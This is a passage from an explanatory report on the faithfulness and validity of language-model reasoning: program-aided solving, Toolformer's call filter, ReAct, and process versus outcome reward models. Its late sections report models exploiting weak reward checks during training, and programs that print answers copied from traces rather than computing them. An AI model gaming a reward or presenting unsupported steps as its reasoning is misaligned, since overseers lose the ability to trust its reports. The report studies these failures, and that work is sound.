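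Liao and colleagues trained their own model to comment on its results, and it answered "None" to both of these questions. It also lost a point on a question about working hours by rounding 377,712.375 up to a whole hour. The researchers advise against using GSM-Hard until someone fixes the errors. Their model scored 50.0% on it, which gave them a reason to look for faults, but readers can verify the faults by hand. They present three cases and do not estimate how many other questions are faulty. A comment on whether the result makes sense would not help with the bakery problem, since 62 loaves is a reasonable number.

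These faults are unlikely to explain the 38-point gap between PAL and chain-of-thought prompting on GSM-Hard, but they make the individual scores less certain. Python handles seven-digit numbers as exactly as small ones, so PAL's drop from 72.0% to 61.2% must come from the model writing different programs, from faulty test items, or from both. Other altered versions of grade-school problems have had similar faults. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* tested GPT-4o and two Claude models on problems with added facts that were meant to be irrelevant. After a filter removed the problems whose added facts were relevant, the drops in accuracy became statistically indistinguishable from zero.

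### Faithful Chain-of-Thought

PAL was meant to improve accuracy. *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar division of labour to make the steps a reliable explanation of the answer. The paper begins with a chain-of-thought trace that gives 0 as the answer to a GSM8K problem, although 0 appears nowhere in the steps.

Their method has two stages. In the translation stage, a language model breaks the question into smaller questions, which it writes as comments, and adds code to answer each one. In the solving stage, a deterministic solver, which always gives the same output for the same input, runs the code. The solver is Python for word problems and, for some other tasks, a program that applies logical rules or searches for a plan.

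The solving stage is faithful by construction because the solver receives only the code. In the notation of Jia and colleagues, let P be the prompt, C the code and A the answer. The code determines the answer, so H(A | C) = 0. The prompt affects the answer only through the code, so I(P; A | C) = 0 as well. This holds for both bakery programs. The one that subtracts the returned loaves is a faithful account of how Python got 62.

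The guarantee does not cover the comments, which the solver ignores. A model could write "add the returned loaves" above a line that subtracts them. Lyu and colleagues tried rejecting programs whose code did not use exactly the earlier results listed in the comments, or whose comments depended on each other in a circle. Accuracy on GSM8K with voting fell by 5.0 points, which suggests that some right answers came from code that did not match its comments.

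The translation stage has no such guarantee either. Lyu and colleagues call it "still opaque", since nothing shows how the model got from the question to the code. The model may have misread the question, guessed, or worked out the answer first and written code to fit. It also supplies facts that the solver cannot check. To determine whether a pear would sink in water, for example, the model supplies the densities of pears and water, and the solver compares them. If the model got a density wrong, the solver would faithfully derive a wrong answer.

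*Logic-LM* (2023), which applies the same idea to logic puzzles, describes its reasoning as faithful "as long as the problem formulation is correct". As this report uses the word, the solving stage is faithful even when the formulation is wrong, but the formulation must be correct for the answer to be right.

Some translation errors show up in the output. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) gives the example of a puzzle that asks whether Harry gains knowledge. The answer depends on two unstated facts that a human reader fills in without noticing: Harry is a person, and *Walden* is a book. If the model leaves them out of the translation, the solver returns "uncertain". The bakery program with the wrong sign is harder to catch because it returns a definite answer.

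With Codex, Faithful Chain-of-Thought scored 72.3% on GSM8K, compared with 63.3% for ordinary chain-of-thought prompting. When the model had to work out the answer itself instead of using the solver, the score was 21.5%, close to the 23.2% that Gao and colleagues found in their version of this experiment.

Lyu and colleagues also had people with programming experience read 100 solutions to word problems, all with right final answers. The readers judged 92 to be completely correct. They found wrong comments in three and wrong code in two, and attributed the other three to flawed questions or their own confusion. That gives a trace error rate of about 5%, though only 20 of the 100 problems came from GSM8K. On yes-or-no questions about general knowledge, the readers accepted only 66.7% of the solutions. One solution had the right answer, that Karachi was part of Alexander the Great's conquests,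 but included the claim that Pakistan contains Afghanistan and India.

### How often the formulation is still wrong

When Python does the arithmetic, the share of wrong answers on GSM8K is a rough measure of how often the model formulates a problem wrongly. PAL with Codex got 28% wrong, and Faithful Chain-of-Thought with GPT-4 got 5.0% wrong. The second figure is no higher than some estimates of the share of flawed problems in the test, so GSM8K is too easy, and its answers too unreliable, to show how often newer models still make formulation errors.

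Harder tests can have worse reference answers. In optimization problems, such as planning production at the lowest cost, the model has to turn a description into variables, limits and a quantity to minimize. *OptiMind* (2025) reports that experts found errors in 50% of the problems in the IndustryOR test collection and 41% of those in OptMATH. Some problems lacked data, some had no solution, and some left unclear whether a quantity had to be a whole number. Specialists spent a month cleaning the collections, with four rounds of review.

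*Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) examines problems whose answers a program can check against every condition, such as fitting a meeting into several calendars or solving a logic grid puzzle. Three reasoning models wrote 2,000 solutions, each a reasoning trace followed by a program. The prompt told the models to leave the solving to the program, but in 85% of the traces they did at least part of it themselves, and in most of those they reached a complete answer.

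Usually the program then computed the answer again from the conditions. But 163 of the 1,791 programs that ran, or 9%, took at least part of the answer from the trace, and 47 printed an answer that they had not computed. For the bakery, such a program could be the single line `print(62)`. Running it is faithful in Lyu and colleagues' sense, but the program doesn't show where the 62 came from.

The cases in which the trace reached a wrong answer are the most informative about formulation. In these cases, 19 programs merely printed the trace's answer and 84 computed an answer independently. Only 32% of the 84 were correct, and 37 printed exactly the same wrong answer as the trace. These programs ran to the end, so the fault probably lay in how the model had understood or encoded the problem. Another language model sorted the programs into these groups, and Amonkar and colleagues caution that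 it may have missed subtler ways of copying from the trace. The sample consists of problems that the models found difficult, so 32% is not their general accuracy. When the trace had the right answer, at least 93% of the programs did too.

To stop models from solving the problem in advance, Amonkar and colleagues replaced the names and numbers in the question with placeholders on two of the tasks, and gave the program the real values only when it ran. This removed 97% of the text in which the models worked on the solution themselves, with no loss of accuracy. In the bakery problem, the model would read that the bakers baked B loaves, sold M and then A, and got R back. It could no longer print a memorized 74 or a 62 from its trace, but it could still wrongly subtract the returned loaves by writing B − M − A − R.

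## Toolformer: keeping the tool calls that help predict the text

PAL's prompt makes the model write a program for every question. In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) wanted to train a model to call a tool only where the tool helps, without paying people to label thousands of examples. They let a model insert tool calls into ordinary web pages and kept the calls whose results made the next words of the page easier to predict.

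A tool call is text that a model writes to use an outside program. Software runs the program and inserts its output into the text. In one example from the Toolformer paper, the model writes "Out of 1400 participants, 400 (or" and then the call `Calculator(400 / 1400)`. The calculator returns 0.29, and the model continues with "29%) passed the test."

### From web pages to training examples

The starting model was GPT-J, which has 6.7 billion parameters. The procedure runs separately for each tool:

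1. A prompt with a few handwritten examples asks GPT-J to add calls to a web page. The software computes, for each position in the page, the probability that GPT-J would start a call there. By default it keeps at most five positions, all with a probability above 5%.
2. GPT-J writes up to five candidate calls for each position.
3. The software executes every call and records the result.
4. A filter discards the calls whose results do not help GPT-J predict the next words enough.
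5. The software inserts the remaining calls and results into the pages, and GPT-J trains on these pages by predicting the next token as usual.

After training, the model generates text normally until it produces an arrow, the symbol that separates a tool call from its result in the training text. The software then pauses generation, runs the tool, inserts the result and lets the model continue.

The pages keep all their original words. Training on them made GPT-J slightly worse at predicting Wikipedia articles, but the inserted calls did not cause this. With calls switched off, the model predicted Wikipedia articles and unseen web pages just as well as a copy of GPT-J trained on the same pages without calls.

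### The filter

The filter compares losses. A loss measures how badly the model predicts the page, and it is low when the model gives a high probability to the words that are actually there. For a call at position i in a page with tokens x₁ to xₙ, the weighted loss is

L(z) = −Σ w₍ⱼ₋ᵢ₎ · log p(xⱼ | z, x₁ … xⱼ₋₁), summed over j from i to n,

where z is extra text placed in front of the page. The weights are 1/3, 4/15, 1/5, 2/15 and 1/15, and then zero, so only the five tokens after the call count. The filter uses two quantities:

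- L⁺ is the loss when z contains the call and its result.
- L⁻ is the lower of two losses, one with no call at all and one with the call but no result.

Toolformer keeps the call if L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ. The threshold τ is 1.0 by default, but 0.5 for the calculator and the translation tool, which produced few usable calls.

L⁻ includes the call without its result because GPT-J sees the whole page when it writes a call, and can copy later words into its question. The question alone might then help predict the text that follows, so a call passes only if its result helps more than the question does.

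Suppose, with invented numbers, that a page reads "The bakery sold 93 loaves in the morning and 39 in the afternoon, 132 in all." GPT-J proposes `Calculator(93 + 39)` just before "132". To keep the example simple, treat 132 as a single token and assume that the call changes only that token's probability. The other four tokens then add the same amount to every loss and cancel out. For "132", the contributions to the loss, using natural logarithms, are:

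- no call, probability 0.02: 1/3 × 3.91 = 1.30
- call without result, probability 0.05: 1/3 × 3.00 = 1.00
- call with result, probability 0.90: 1/3 × 0.11 = 0.04

The lower of the first two losses is 1.00, so L⁻ − L⁺ = 0.96. The calculator call passes because its threshold is 0.5, but a Wikipedia search with the same score would fail because its threshold is 1.0. If only the first token's probability changes, the result must make that token about 4.5 times as probable to reach a threshold of 0.5, and about 20 times as probable to reach 1.0.

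### Useful calls and useless ones

The filter measures whether a result helps predict the existing page, not whether the page is true or whether there was a good reason for the call. If the bakery page had wrongly given the total as 142, the correct call would return 132 and probably fail the filter, while a call with a miscopied number, `Calculator(93 + 49)`, would return 142 and pass.

Schick and colleagues print ten calls with their scores (L⁻ − L⁺) and their own judgement of whether each is useful. Six of them are:

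| Call and result | Next words on the page | Score | Useful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator: 735 / 499 → 1.47 | "1.47 (735 / 499) times hotter" | 1.59 | yes |
| Search: "Fast train success" → a passage about a song called "Fast Train" | "Don't wait weeks" | 0.92 | no |
| Translation: "Os Melhores Escolas em Jersey" → "The Best Schools in Jersey" | "On this page you can search" | 0.70 | yes |
| Calendar → Friday, April 19, 2013 | "Easter Egg Hunt" | 0.33 | yes |
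| Calculator: 85 / 23 → 3.70 | "65% had a cardiac aetiology" | −0.02 | no |
| Question answering: "Who was last time I was with?" → "The Last Time" | "him I asked" | −1.23 | no |

The first call repeats the page author's own calculation, dividing the temperature of Venus, 735 kelvin, by the 499 kelvin the author would expect if its atmosphere were like Earth's.

The search for "Fast train success", from a page headed "Catch this fast train to success!", returned a passage about a 1971 single. The passage has nothing to do with the page but still lowered the loss by 0.92. The default threshold of 1.0 excludes this search. A threshold of 0.5 would have kept it and more than tripled the number of training examples with searches, from 60,974 to 207,241. The default also excludes the calendar call before "Easter Egg Hunt", although the researchers considered it useful.

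The calculation 85 / 23 is set up wrongly, although the calculator did the division correctly. According to the page, 85 patients, or 23% of the total, reached a hospital ward alive. Dividing 85 by 0.23 would give the total number of patients, about 370, but dividing by 23 gives the number of patients per percentage point. The call scored badly because 3.70 does not help to predict "65%", and it could have passed if the page had contained the same mistaken calculation.

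Schick and colleagues suggest that some useless calls in the training data may help by teaching the model not to "blindly follow" every result, though the model can then also ignore a correct one.

*RLP* (2025) later applied a similar criterion to reasoning traces. During training, the model writes a short chain of thought before predicting the next token of an ordinary text, and its reward depends on how much the thought raises the probability of the actual token. A false thought that happened to raise that probability would also be rewarded.

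### What the result of a tool is worth

Toolformer's five tools differ in how much their results prove.

| Tool | How it works | What its result establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Calculator | A Python script for the four basic operations | The value of the expression, rounded to two decimal places |
| Calendar | Returns the current date | The date, if the clock is right |
| Wikipedia search | Ranks passages by the words they share with the query | That Wikipedia contains this passage, which may concern something else |
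| Question answering | Atlas, a language model that looks up documents | Only that Atlas gave this answer |
| Translation | NLLB, a translation model with 600 million parameters | Only that NLLB gave this translation |

The calculator is exact except for rounding, which can matter. For example, it returns 0.00 for 1 / 400. The calendar was less reliable during training than the table suggests, because the researchers took the date from the web page's address, if it contained one, and assumed the page was written that day.

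Toolformer's question-answering and translation tools are themselves language models, so their output can be as plausible and as wrong as Toolformer's own. In one of the paper's examples, Atlas, the question-answering model, gives the length of the Nile as 6,853 km, the page gives the same figure, and the call scores 2.08. Atlas and the page could both have taken the figure from the same mistaken source, so their agreement doesn't prove that it is correct.

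### Results on word problems

Schick and colleagues tested the model on three collections of math word problems, without worked examples in the prompt. The table shows the percentage of final answers that were correct.

| Model | ASDiv | SVAMP | MAWPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, trained on the same pages without calls | 9.6 | 5.0 | 9.3 |
| Toolformer, calls disabled | 14.8 | 6.3 | 15.0 |
| Toolformer | 40.4 | 29.4 | 44.0 |
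| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | 14.0 | 10.0 | 19.8 |

Toolformer did far better than GPT-3, which is about 25 times as large but had no calculator. Comparing Toolformer's scores with and without calls enabled is more informative, since it isolates the effect of the tools. Even with calls disabled, Toolformer beat the copy of GPT-J trained without calls by 1.3 to 5.7 points. The researchers suspect that it learned some arithmetic from the many calculations in its training pages.

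Toolformer called the calculator on 97.9% of the problems but got between 56% and 71% of the answers wrong. The calculator makes only rounding errors, so most of the wrong answers must come from the expression the model wrote or from how it used the result.

Luo, Gema and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Training Large Language Models for Tool-Use Without Demonstrations*, replaced the loss filter with a check on the final answer. They had Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) answer questions with access to tools and kept the traces that ended in the right answer, assuming these were valid. Training on these traces improved accuracy on questions about obscure facts but gave mixed results elsewhere, including on GSM8K.

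In one of their examples, the model has to total a patient's costs: $200 for a cast, a 30-minute visit at $300 an hour, 30 pills at $4 each and two hours of parking at $6 an hour. Without tools, the model put the visit at $45 instead of $150, then added 200, 45, 120 and 12 and got 477 instead of 377. With the calculator, it wrote a single correct expression and got the right answer, $482.

### Does the model decide when to call?

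Toolformer's 97.9% rate of calculator calls depends on a rule that the researchers added, although the paper describes the calls as the model's decision. A language model normally starts a call only when the opening marker is the most probable next token, but Schick and colleagues made Toolformer start one whenever the marker was among the ten most probable.

The Toolformer paper measured the effect of this rule on two tests of factual knowledge. On WebQS, a set of questions people had asked online, the model called a tool for 8.5% of questions under the normal rule, 99.3% when the marker only had to be in the top three, and 100% with the top ten. Accuracy rose from 19.3% under the normal rule to 26.3% under both looser rules. On T-REx, where the model completes statements of fact, it called a tool for 40.3% of statements under the normal rule and 98.1% with the top ten.

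There was some evidence that, under the normal rule, the model tended to skip the tool where it needed it less. It was right on 44.3% of the T-REx statements for which it made no call, compared with 34.9% of all T-REx statements when calls were disabled. On WebQS the difference was only one percentage point, and the pattern disappeared under the looser rules. For the word problems, the 97.9% call rate means that the marker was nearly always among the ten most probable tokens, which is much weaker than a preference for calling.

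The researchers also allowed only one call per input, to stop the model from calling tools endlessly. To complete "Cristiano Ronaldo plays for", a model would ideally get the date from the calendar and then look up Ronaldo's club on that date. Toolformer could not do this, and would have had difficulty even without the limit, because the training calls were sampled independently and so no example used one tool's output as another's input. It also could not rephrase a failed search or look through several results. Schick and colleagues add that small changes in the input's wording often affected whether the model made a call, and that more than a million documents yielded only a few thousand useful calculator calls.

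### ReAct: thoughts between the actions

Toolformer doesn't write a reason for its calls. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) had already prompted models to write one before each call. A ReAct trace alternates between thoughts, actions and observations. A thought is ordinary text and has no effect outside the trace. An action is a call, and the observation is what the tool returns. The model reads each observation before it writes the next thought, so it can make several calls and change its plan.

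For factual questions, PaLM 540B could search for a Wikipedia page and get its first five sentences, look up a word on that page, or finish with an answer. One question was which president was in office when a US Navy admiral who had worked with the author David Chanoff was ambassador to the United Kingdom. The model searched for Chanoff, then for the admiral, William J. Crowe, and answered Bill Clinton.

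On HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require at least two Wikipedia passages, ReAct scored 27.4% and chain-of-thought prompting without tools scored 29.4%. On Fever, where the model judges whether Wikipedia supports a claim, ReAct outscored chain-of-thought prompting, 60.9% to 56.3%. Combining the two methods gave the best results on both tests.

Yao and colleagues then read 200 HotpotQA traces, half from each method and half of each group with right answers.

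| What they found | ReAct | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers with invented facts or steps | 6% | 14% |
| Wrong answers due to invented facts or steps | 0% | 56% |
| Wrong answers due to faulty reasoning | 47% | 16% |
| Wrong answers due to a useless search result | 23% | not applicable |
| Answers marked wrong only because of their wording | 29% | 28% |

The drop from 56% to 0% is far too large to be chance and is good evidence that looking things up reduces invented facts. The difference among correct answers is much less certain because it is three traces against seven.

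Faulty reasoning was more common with ReAct, leading to wrong answers on about 34% of all questions, compared with about 11% for chain-of-thought prompting, although the two methods had similar overall error rates. With ReAct, the model often repeated the same thoughts and actions in a loop. The researchers believe that ReAct's fixed format makes the reasoning less flexible.

A trace can also contain real search results and still be invalid. When asked which board game came out first, *San Marco* or *About Time*, the model searches for *San Marco* and finds a district of Venice. Its search for *About Time* finds nothing. It then writes that *About Time* is a 2013 film and ends with "So San Marco came out first", which is the right answer. But neither the district nor the film is a board game, and the claim about the film did not come from the search.

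*Beyond Correctness* (2025) looks for such faults by checking whether each search follows from the thought before it, whether the next thought uses the search results properly, and whether the collected information supports the answer. The San Marco trace passes the first check and fails the other two. *Beyond Correctness* calls all three "faithfulness", but they concern whether the steps support one another, which is closer to validity as defined here. A trace could pass all three even if the model had known the answer from the start.

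Yao and colleagues write that people can inspect the thoughts to understand what the model's actions are based on. Their main evidence that the thoughts matter comes from ALFWorld, a text game with household tasks. The best ReAct prompt succeeded in 71% of games, compared with 45% for the best prompt without thoughts.

Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, tested whether the content of the thoughts was responsible. They replaced the thoughts in the ALFWorld examples with a stock phrase that had no information about the task. Success rates changed little for two versions of GPT-3.5, from 27.6% to 30% and from 44.7% to 41%, and rose from 23.3% to 36.6% for GPT-4, but Claude Opus's rate fell from 56.6% to 30%. They concluded that the content of the thoughts has little influence, which fits the results for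 the GPT models but not for Claude Opus. As in the experiment with invalid steps about Leah's chocolates, they changed the examples in the prompt, so the results do not show whether a model relies on the thoughts it writes itself.

### How developers train tool use now

Developers now train models on whole tasks with tools and reward them for passing a check. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning on automatically generated tasks, each with a problem, an environment and a verification system. When Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, gave Python to two Qwen3 reasoning models, the models made almost no calls and their accuracy fell, so the researchers trained them first on another model's tool-use traces and then with a reward for the final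 answer alone. Other methods also grade the calls. The method in *Controllable and Verifiable Tool-Use Data Synthesis for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares them with reference calls where it can and has a language model judge the rest. Models can learn to exploit a weak check, and DeepSeek reports that its models frequently tried to do so during training.

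## Grading each step instead of only the answer

Checking only the final answer does not distinguish valid reasoning from reasoning that reaches the right answer by luck. Researchers therefore trained language models to grade the steps as well. They used these graders first to choose among finished solutions and later to set rewards during training.

### A model that ranks solutions

The first grader for GSM8K learned from final answers alone. Cobbe and colleagues called it a verifier, although its output is only an estimated probability that a solution is right. They built it in three steps:

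1. Train one model, the generator, on the human-written solutions.
2. Let it write 100 solutions to each training problem, and label each solution by whether its final answer is right.
3. Train a second model, the verifier, to predict this label after every token of the solution.

For a new problem, the generator writes 100 solutions and the system returns the one with the highest verifier score. With this method, a 6-billion-parameter generator slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter generator that wrote one solution per problem.

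Accuracy rose with the number of candidate solutions up to about 400 per problem, then fell. The researchers attribute the drop to longer searches being more likely to find a wrong solution that the verifier scores highly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one wrong solution in 1,000 gets a top score. A batch of 100 wrong solutions then has about a 10% chance of containing at least one of these, and a batch of 1,000 has about a 63% chance.

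A large generator with a small verifier also did better than a small generator with a large verifier, which suggests that the verifier often relied on coarse cues. Yet in one published example, the verifier gave a low score to a solution with a right answer but a faulty explanation, even though its training data labeled such solutions as correct.

### Labels for answers and labels for steps

In 2022, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind used GSM8K to compare training with outcome feedback, which depends only on the final answer, and training with process feedback, which depends on each step. All their systems started from the same 70-billion-parameter language model.

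To provide process feedback, annotators read a problem, its reference solution and a solution by the model, then marked the first step with a major mistake. A step had a major mistake if it gave incorrect information or if the model would have to undo it to reach the correct solution. After cleaning, the training data contained 9,856 labelled steps from 1,560 solutions to 530 problems.

The researchers trained two reward models, which are models that score another model's output. Both predict "correct" or "incorrect" after each step. The *outcome-supervised reward model* learns from labels that depend on the final answer, so every step in a solution gets the same label. The *process-supervised reward model*, usually shortened to process reward model, learns whether all the steps so far are correct. Two of the faulty bakery traces show the difference:

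| Trace | Outcome labels | Process labels |
|---|---|---|
| 93 + 39 = 132, then 200 − 132 − 6 = 62 | incorrect, incorrect | correct, incorrect |
| 93 + 39 = 120, then 200 − 120 − 6 = 74 | correct, correct | incorrect, incorrect |

Uesato and colleagues had so few annotated solutions that they initialized their process reward model with the parameters of the outcome-supervised one. The process reward model was therefore trained on both step labels and final-answer labels.

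The model that writes the solutions can also learn from either kind of feedback. In the version closest to pure process feedback, the researchers trained it on the human-written solutions. In the version closest to pure outcome feedback, the model began with five worked examples in its prompt and wrote 96 solutions to each training problem. The researchers then trained it on the solutions with the right final answer and repeated the cycle.

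### Similar answers, different steps

Uesato and colleagues estimated the trace error rate by having two people rate 200 solutions with the right answer from each system and mark any incorrect steps. At test time, a system wrote 96 solutions and chose one, either by a vote on the answer or with the help of a reward model.

| Training | Choice among 96 solutions | Final-answer error | Trace error (range) |
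|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | vote | 23.5% | 19.8% (7.9–31.7) |
| Human-written solutions | vote | 22.3% | 11.4% (4.8–18.0) |
| Final answers | outcome-supervised model | 16.6% | 12.4% (2.1–22.8) |
| Human-written solutions | outcome-supervised model | 14.8% | 4.4% (0.6–8.3) |
| Human-written solutions | process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% (0.5–6.5) |
| Scores from outcome-supervised model | outcome-supervised model | 13.8% | 5.5% (2.6–8.4) |
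| Human-written solutions, then scores from outcome-supervised model | outcome-supervised model | 12.7% | 3.4% (0.0–6.8) |
| Human-written solutions, then scores from process reward model | process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% (0.5–7.1) |

When answers were chosen by vote, the model trained on final answers and the model trained on human-written solutions had almost the same final-answer error, 23.5% and 22.3%, but their trace errors were 19.8% and 11.4%. Adding a reward model improved both systems but did not close the gap in trace error. The paper lists a trace error of 14.0% for PaLM 540B.

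The system trained on final answers produced one particularly bad trace. In the problem, Tyrion changes his face mask twice every time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. The task is to find how many masks he uses every 2 days. The system correctly calculates 6 masks a day, but then writes that Tyrion "goes out 6 face masks" daily and that a day contains 2 days. It multiplies 6 by 2 and answers 12. Because 12 is correct, the training signal would favour this trace as much as a sensible one.

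The ranges reflect how often the two raters disagreed. The lower figure is the share of traces in which both raters found an error, and the upper figure is the share in which at least one did. For the system with 19.8% trace error, both raters found an error in 7.9% of the traces, and only one did in another 23.8%. For the best system, the raters never both found an error in the same trace. A difference such as 3.4% against 3.8% is therefore meaningless. The gap between about 4% and 12% or more is better supported, though those ranges also overlap.

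Wei and colleagues found two faulty chains in 50 for LaMDA 137B, which is close to the 3.4% rate for DeepMind's best system but not directly comparable. The DeepMind system solved 87% of GSM8K and LaMDA only about 14%, so the DeepMind sample included harder problems with more opportunities for a wrong step. The DeepMind raters also used a fixed definition of a major mistake, which the earlier audit lacked.

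To the researchers' surprise, the outcome-supervised model's predictions on 913 steps labelled in both ways agreed with the process labels 85% of the time and with outcome labels, the kind it was trained on, only 77% of the time. Part of this gap could be an artefact, since a correct first step gets the outcome label "incorrect" if the solution goes wrong later, which no grader can foresee. But the result was similar for final steps alone. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a correct step is easier for a model than working out the final answer internally and checking the solution against it. They warn that this may not hold in fields other than mathematics, where wrong steps may lead to the desired result more often.

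This also explains how outcome labels could produce traces with fairly few errors. When the researchers rewarded solutions for scoring well with the outcome-supervised model, instead of directly for a right answer, trace error fell from 12.4% to 5.5%. Apart from the five worked examples in the prompt, this system used no human-written steps or step labels.

### 800,000 step labels

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) repeated the comparison in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, with almost 50 times as many annotated solutions. They used graders based on GPT-4 and problems from MATH, which are much harder than those in GSM8K. People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or neutral, usually stopping at the first negative step. The researchers mainly chose solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from their current grader, because the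 grader had to be mistaken about at least one step in each.

The grader multiplies its probabilities for the separate steps to get a solution's score, which is the probability that every step is correct. Suppose it gives 0.98 to the first line of the bakery trace that ends in 62 and 0.10 to the second, so the trace scores 0.098. A correct trace whose lines get 0.98 and 0.95 would score 0.93 and rank first.

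The process reward model picked a solution with the right answer on 78.2% of 500 test problems, choosing from up to 1,860 solutions per problem. The outcome-supervised model did only slightly better than a majority vote. On 234 questions from recent school science exams and mathematics competitions, with 100 solutions per question, the process reward model scored 72.9%, the outcome-supervised model 63.8% and the majority vote 61.3%.

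The comparison was uneven because the two large graders had trained on different solutions. The researchers therefore trained smaller graders on identical solutions, using the large process reward model instead of human annotators to supply the labels, and the graders trained on step labels still performed better. Lightman and colleagues attribute the similar final-answer errors in the DeepMind experiment to its small number of step labels. In their own data, a little process feedback worked about as well as a lot of outcome feedback.

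All the OpenAI scores count final answers, so they do not show how many of the chosen solutions had valid steps. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites an estimate that about 20% of the labels are wrong.

Later researchers looked for cheaper labels. Math-Shepherd, a 2023 method described in *LeanPRM* (2026), samples several continuations from a step and estimates the step's quality from how many reach the right answer. A false step can therefore get a good label if the model usually recovers from it. *LeanPRM* instead takes its labels from the proof checker Lean.

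### When flawed solutions earn the reward

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards usually relies on the final answer again, and a large share of the solutions it rewards may contain faulty reasoning. In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a 32-billion-parameter model to check the reasoning in solutions to competition-style problems that had reached the right answer. The model found errors in 20% to 40% of these solutions, which came from three models that had not yet gone through the training under study.

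When Ding and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model, its accuracy rose steadily but the share of flawed solutions stayed at around 30%. One might have expected that share to fall as the model improved, because flawed solutions were less common on problems that a model solved more reliably.

There is nevertheless an argument that rewarding only answers improves steps. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, set it out for GRPO, a common training method in which a model makes a group of attempts at each problem. An attempt's *advantage* is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation σ. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely. Let

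- p be the share of attempts with a valid trace,
- α be the probability of a right answer after a valid trace, and
- β be the probability of a right answer after an invalid one.

If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise, the average reward is μ = pα + (1 − p)β. For a large group, the expected advantages are

valid trace: (α − μ)/σ = (1 − p)(α − β)/σ

invalid trace: (β − μ)/σ = −p(α − β)/σ.

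If valid traces are more likely than invalid ones to end in a right answer (α > β), the first expression is positive and the second is negative. Training then favours valid traces on average, even though the reward does not depend directly on whether a trace is valid.

Training still rewards an invalid trace that reaches the right answer, even when invalid traces have a negative advantage on average. Suppose 20% of traces are valid (p = 0.2), and valid traces reach the right answer 90% of the time (α = 0.9) and invalid ones 30% of the time (β = 0.3). The average reward is then 0.42, so before division by σ, the expected advantage is 0.48 for valid traces and −0.12 for invalid ones. But every attempt with a right answer has an advantage of 0.58, whether or not its steps are valid, and 57% of these attempts have invalid traces. A bad habit that reliably produces right answers, such as recalling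 them from memory, would therefore become more common. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption α > β can fail and that training may then reinforce wrong reasoning.

Their experiments compared a 32-billion-parameter model before and after such training. The usual measure, Pass@K, is the probability that at least one of K attempts has the right answer. With many attempts each, the untrained model caught up with the trained one on this measure and sometimes overtook it. Their stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt only if the trace is valid too. On this measure, the trained model stayed ahead for every K up to 1,024 on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American mathematics competition. The benefit was less clear on two other problem sets that the untrained model could already solve in a few attempts, and absent on a set with many physics problems.

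An 8-billion-parameter model judged each of these traces several times, and the researchers checked some of its verdicts by hand. In their training run, the share of right-answer traces with valid reasoning rose steadily, unlike in the run by Ding and colleagues. The two studies used different models and judges, and either difference could explain the disagreement. Many right-answer traces were still flawed after 180 training steps, when the model got nearly all the easier training questions right.

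### Miracle steps

In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), four annotators examined solutions that reached the right answer, written by a 4-billion-parameter model trained on final answers. They sorted the flawed ones into six kinds.

| Flaw | Count | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked condition | 34 | Dividing by x without ruling out x = 0 |
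| Numerical coincidence | 22 | Crossing out both sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4 |
| Rule from a few cases | 21 | Trying n = 1, 2 and 3, then claiming a result for every n |
| Miracle step | 21 | Writing the correct x = 1003 after confused steps that do not lead to it |
| Unproved assumption | 18 | Assuming that a triangle is equilateral |
| Error that does not matter | 15 | Getting x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value |

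Several of these are gaps in rigour that a reader of school problems might accept, so how many solutions are judged flawed depends on the standard of proof as well as on the model.

To investigate where the right answers after miracle steps came from, Mang and colleagues had the model answer without writing any steps and collected its 64 most probable answers. The right answer was among them for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of those with other kinds of flaw. The researchers suspect that the model had memorized some answers and jumped to them when its derivation failed. But appearing among 64 candidates is weak evidence of memorization, and they call the link correlational.

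The researchers also tested four leading models of 2025 on 32 questions. GPT-5 had flawed steps in 4 of its 29 solutions with correct answers, and o4-mini had them in 12 of 25. These rates don't apply to ordinary problems, because the researchers had picked questions on which the small model had reached the right answer only through flawed steps.

To discourage such solutions, the researchers replaced the answer check with a rubric of criteria for each problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the rubrics, and a small model learned to score solutions against them from 0 to 10. On AIME 2024, the share of problems with at least one valid solution among 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% with the answer reward to 62.6% with the rubrics. Across their tests, miracle steps fell from 175 to 50. Errors that did not affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, which the researchers attributed to longer derivations with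 more room for small slips.

Gemini 2.5 Pro also judged whether the final solutions were valid, so errors it consistently misses could affect both the training and the measured result. In a manual check, its judgments agreed well with those of human annotators and did not favor the rubric-trained model, so missed errors are unlikely to explain the whole gain.

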